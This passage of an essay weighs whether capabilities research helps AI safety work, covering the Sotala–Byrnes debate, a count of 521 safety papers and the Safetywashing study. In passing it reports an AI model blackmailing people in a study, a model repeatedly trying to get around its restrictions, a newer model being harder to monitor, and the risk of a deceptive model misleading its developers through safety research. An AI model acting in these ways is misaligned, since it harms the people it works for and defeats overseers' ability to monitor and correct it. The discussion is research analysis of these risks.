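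The Sokoban agent supports both sides. Nobody could have found its plans before DeepMind built it, but building it did not reveal them. Scaling laws fit Sotala's premise better, because capabilities researchers were themselves trying to explain what drives performance. However, the laws explained average loss, not which abilities a model would gain.

Another commenter thought the value of capabilities research depends on its type. For example, someone could try to produce AGI by simulating evolution on a huge scale. If that worked, it would probably produce a system nobody could interpret, and the experience of building the simulator would do little to help people understand it. The commenter also distinguished published results, which anyone can use to build AGI, from results a group keeps private. A company could in principle study a new capability privately and publish only the methods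 for inspecting it, though outsiders would then have to trust its account of what it found.

Capabilities research has thus given safety researchers many systems to study but few explanations of them. This weakens Sotala's argument but doesn't refute it, because having systems to study is also useful.

### Whether an early start buys time

Byrnes's main objection is that extra capabilities research gives safety researchers the right kind of system earlier, but not for longer. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040, and researchers could see roughly how it would work from 2036 onward. If extra capabilities research moved everything forward by five years, those four years would run from 2031 to 2035 instead, and safety researchers would lose five years of earlier work. Byrnes compared this to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years.

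An early start lengthens the final period only if something other than capabilities research limits how soon AGI arrives. Sotala suggested that computing power could be that limit. If chips improve at their own pace, researchers who discover the right methods early can study small versions while they wait for the hardware. Byrnes doubted this because existing hardware was probably enough to run AGI once someone found the right algorithms. Byrnes also argued that neuroscience can't be an independent limit, because any part of it that helps people build AGI is itself capabilities research.

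Later experience fits Sotala's assumption about computing power somewhat better. Developers have kept needing much more compute for each generation of language models. But capabilities research also loosens the compute limit that was supposed to slow developers down, because better models attract investment that companies spend on chips.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that hardly anyone believes the argument that the hibernation comparison refutes. Sotala had claimed that capabilities research now would allow a longer period of effective work, which is different from wanting AGI sooner. Byrnes then added a discussion of this more careful argument, citing Sotala and Rohin Shah as proponents, but still rejected it because it requires unreliable guesses about which obstacles to AGI will come first.

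Byrnes also thinks the last years before AGI will be a bad time to do safety research, whatever researchers know by then. A careful developer will be under pressure to release its system before a less careful one does. Hiring ten times as many people won't make conceptual work go ten times faster, and counterintuitive ideas take years to win over a field. Researchers who see a system deceive people may not know how to fix it. They might train it in a way that only makes the deception harder to detect, or conclude too late that the system needs to be rebuilt from scratch.

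One commenter under Sotala's post drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the pressure of those years. If safety research has lagged far behind, decision-makers who see a near-AGI system might be alarmed enough to regulate, which could stretch the last stage from two years to eight, whereas if it has kept pace, a company can cite its safety tests and continue. This argument assumes that governments would respond to visible failures by imposing long delays, and it would be reckless to weaken safety research in the hope that they will.

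### Ten years or six

Another participant in the thread framed the disagreement as a choice between ten years before AGI, with only the last two spent working on the kind of system that becomes AGI, and six years, all spent on that kind of system.

The answer depends on how useful safety research is before the right kind of system exists. Let w be the value of a year of such early research, as a fraction of the value of a year with the right system. The choice is then between

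2 + 8w and 6

The two paths are equal when w is 0.5. If early research is worth a quarter as much, the ten-year path gives the equivalent of four good years, so the six-year path is better. At three quarters, the ten-year path gives eight and is better.

Nobody has measured w, and it must differ between kinds of research. Sotala's abandoned strategy papers suggest a low value. The idea of a mesa-optimizer suggests a higher one, since Hubinger and colleagues described such systems in 2019, years before Taufeeque and colleagues identified the Sokoban agent as an example. The formula also treats all years as equally productive, although the field is growing. Another commenter preferred longer timelines for this reason, noting that new training programmes for safety researchers take years to produce results.

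If AGI will be a descendant of today's language models, however, safety researchers are already working on the right kind of system. Every extra year before AGI is then fully useful to them, so ten years is better than six. A commenter made a similar point in 2022, saying that the case for more capabilities had probably been stronger before powerful language models existed. Sotala's argument now works best for people who expect AGI to come from a different kind of system, but they would have to explain why research on stronger language models helps anyone understand that system.

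### A count of 521 safety contributions

Even if the right kind of system already exists, safety researchers may need the strongest version of it. An analysis posted on LessWrong in September 2026 tried to measure how often they do. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from three annual reviews of technical AI safety, covering work from 2019 to 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score each one on a four-level scale:

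1. The result did not depend on experiments with AI models, as with a mathematical proof.
2. Models below the frontier were sufficient.
3. Stronger models helped but were not necessary (capability-assisted).
4. A frontier model was necessary (frontier-dependent).

Using a frontier model was not enough for a score of 4. For instance, a 2025 study of whether AI agents would blackmail people included several leading models but scored 3, because DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed someone in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

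GPT-5.6 Sol could score 477 of the contributions. Only 13 of them were frontier-dependent:

| Contributions | Score 1 or 2 | Capability-assisted | Frontier-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 scored | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| 96 most cited per year | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Involving a frontier AI company | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| From other known organisations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Influential work relied on strong models more often than other work did. Seven of the 13 frontier-dependent contributions were among the most cited. Frontier companies took part in 36% of the papers with known affiliations but 52% of the most cited ones. Their access to strong models may explain this difference, but so may their money, staff and the attention that anything they publish receives.

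Differences between subfields were larger. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% were capability-assisted. Control and monitoring, which includes methods for supervising a model that may be working against its users, had the highest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%. That makes sense, because such supervision is hard to test on a model too weak to get around it.

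The field has not become more dependent on frontier models as models have improved. The frontier-dependent share was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025. The share scoring 1 or 2 changed more, falling from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023. The author suggests that capable chat models caused this drop by giving researchers something new to experiment on. If so, capabilities progress opened up new safety research around 2023, but the much stronger models since then have not produced another shift of that size.

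### How far to trust the count

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, assigned the scores, and the author checked only ten by hand. The author and the model agreed on five. In the other five, one gave a 2 and the other a 3. The model gave the higher score in four of those, so the capability-assisted share is probably too high. None of the ten had a score of 4, so the check doesn't show how accurate the model is on the most important category.

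Other checks suggest that the frontier-dependent share is small. The model rescored a sample of 100 papers under instructions that made it more likely to find dependence on strong models, and it still gave only 5% of them a 4. Even if all 44 contributions without a score were frontier-dependent, the share would be about 11%.

Some of the 13 may not belong there. One is OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, which trained o1 to reason about written safety rules before answering. It scored 4 partly because the study included no weaker model that showed the same result. But this reflects which models OpenAI tested and doesn't show that the method would fail on a weaker one.

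A more serious problem is that the dataset contains only public work. Companies may keep private the findings that depend most on frontier models, especially those about unreleased models. A count also gives every contribution the same weight, although one warning about a new danger can matter more than a hundred small improvements to a method. Weighting by citations corrects for this only roughly, because citations measure attention rather than importance.

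The scale also can't show what would have happened if capabilities research had stopped. An open model that was far from the frontier in 2025 could have been well ahead of it in 2020. A study that used such a model scores 2, although it would have been impossible without five years of progress. The count is therefore better evidence about the effects of a pause in 2025 than of an earlier one. If frontier development had paused in 2025, researchers could have continued most of the kinds of work they were publishing.

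The count may miss that some findings mainly concern risks created by the same models that were needed to discover them. OpenAI, for example, discovered that a long-running model kept trying to get around its restrictions, and later that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Such findings are a good reason to test a new model before releasing it, but a weak reason to build one unless a competitor would soon have built something similar and tested it less carefully.

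### When better models score better on safety

Capabilities research could also help safety without producing any insights, if stronger models behave better. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety examined this possibility in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis to find the weighting that best captures the differences between models. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test.

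For n models without ties, the usual measure of this match is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

Scores on many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, closely tracked general capability. Chinchilla outscored Gopher on TruthfulQA because of a better balance between model size and training text. A company could present such a gain as progress in safety when it had only built a better model, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Scores on other tests, such as some for bias and for flattering users, did not improve in step with capability. On WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did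 worse on safety because they had more of that knowledge.

A high correlation means that the score would probably have risen anyway, so funders may do more good by spending extra safety money elsewhere. The test can still measure something useful, since fewer false statements are good for users whatever caused the improvement. The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the improvement, because companies have often put more effort into safety training as their models got stronger, and the comparison can't fully separate the two.

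In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on *Safetywashing*, advised researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities and to avoid work that mainly advances capabilities in the name of safety. By this standard, RLHF is a doubtful case because it improved both. Interpretability usually does better, although even the Sokoban researchers found a way to make their agent solve larger levels.

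Correlations measured on 2024 models may also not hold for later ones. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and broke fewer rules in OpenAI's tests, but its reasoning reveals less, so one safety property improved with capability while another got worse.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Stronger models can also do safety research themselves, and the resulting insights may concern a different system. The Steerling-8B team used a language model to tag its training text, and the 521-paper analysis used one to score papers. Supporters of automated alignment research want AI systems to do most of the work of forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results.

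A commenter under Byrnes's post used this prospect to argue for reaching the last stage sooner. In early 2023 perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety. If automated research had begun then, about a third of it might have gone to safety. Two years later there might be eight companies, and the share could be an eighth. The commenter listed the assumptions behind this estimate, including that AI systems can do useful alignment research before they become dangerous, but did not claim that all of them were true. The estimate also covers only the share of research that goes to safety, and an eighth of a much larger total could be more than a third of a small one.

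*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues against prioritizing faster development of the abilities that AI systems need for alignment research. Ordinary AI research may need the same abilities, so capabilities would speed up too. The post also argues that trust is likely to be a bigger obstacle than skill, because more capable models will probably have the skill anyway. A deceptive model could mislead its developers through the safety research they asked it to do.

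People can reduce this risk when they can check the results. If an AI system proposes a way to remove a backdoor, researchers can plant backdoors in other models and test whether the method removes them. They have no such test for an argument about how a far more capable system would behave, so errors or deliberate deception in conceptual work would be much harder to catch.

Speeding up safety research also helps only if capabilities research speeds up less. Suppose a safety team needs ten months to prepare for each new generation of models, and a new generation arrives every eight. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the team needs one month but has only 0.8, so it is still late and has less time to notice mistakes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, describes automated alignment research as very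 important but treats restraint on capabilities as a separate requirement, because developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next generation will be safe.

### What the companies argued in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic said in 2023 that the need to do safety research on frontier models was a major reason the company exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same year that discussing safety and capabilities separately was a false dichotomy, and that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". He added that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. Both companies sell access to their models, so they had a financial interest in the view that capable models help safety research.

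Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that capabilities were far ahead of alignment and of any understanding of what happens inside the systems. The count of 521 contributions gives this some support. If researchers could do most safety work on models that already existed, lack of time was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of stronger models. Altman's claim about OpenAI's best work is harder to test, because the most cited papers use strong models more often but rarely require them.

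In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued more narrowly that researchers should share information about what existing language models can do, even if this attracts more investment in AI, because people who underestimate the technology will prepare badly for it. He also thought that agents built from language models had safety advantages because they work through steps that people can read. That advantage has shrunk now that Astra can do more without writing out its steps. But the argument for sharing information doesn't depend on that advantage or on building more capable models.

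By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower AI development. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace of frontier development needs to be managed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

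This is consistent with what the companies said in 2023, since safety researchers could need frontier models and still not have time to finish studying each generation before the next arrives. But it means rejecting the idea that building stronger models is enough for safety research to keep pace. A slowdown would probably delay evaluation and control research most, since much of that work concerns the newest models, and would hardly affect theory.

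Companies could make better use of the extra time by giving outsiders access to the models they already have. In the 521-paper analysis, 72% of the most cited papers with identifiable models used both open and closed models, compared with 64% of papers overall. Few papers in either group used only closed models rented from a company. Being able to repeat an experiment on many different models may therefore matter more for good safety research than having the strongest one.
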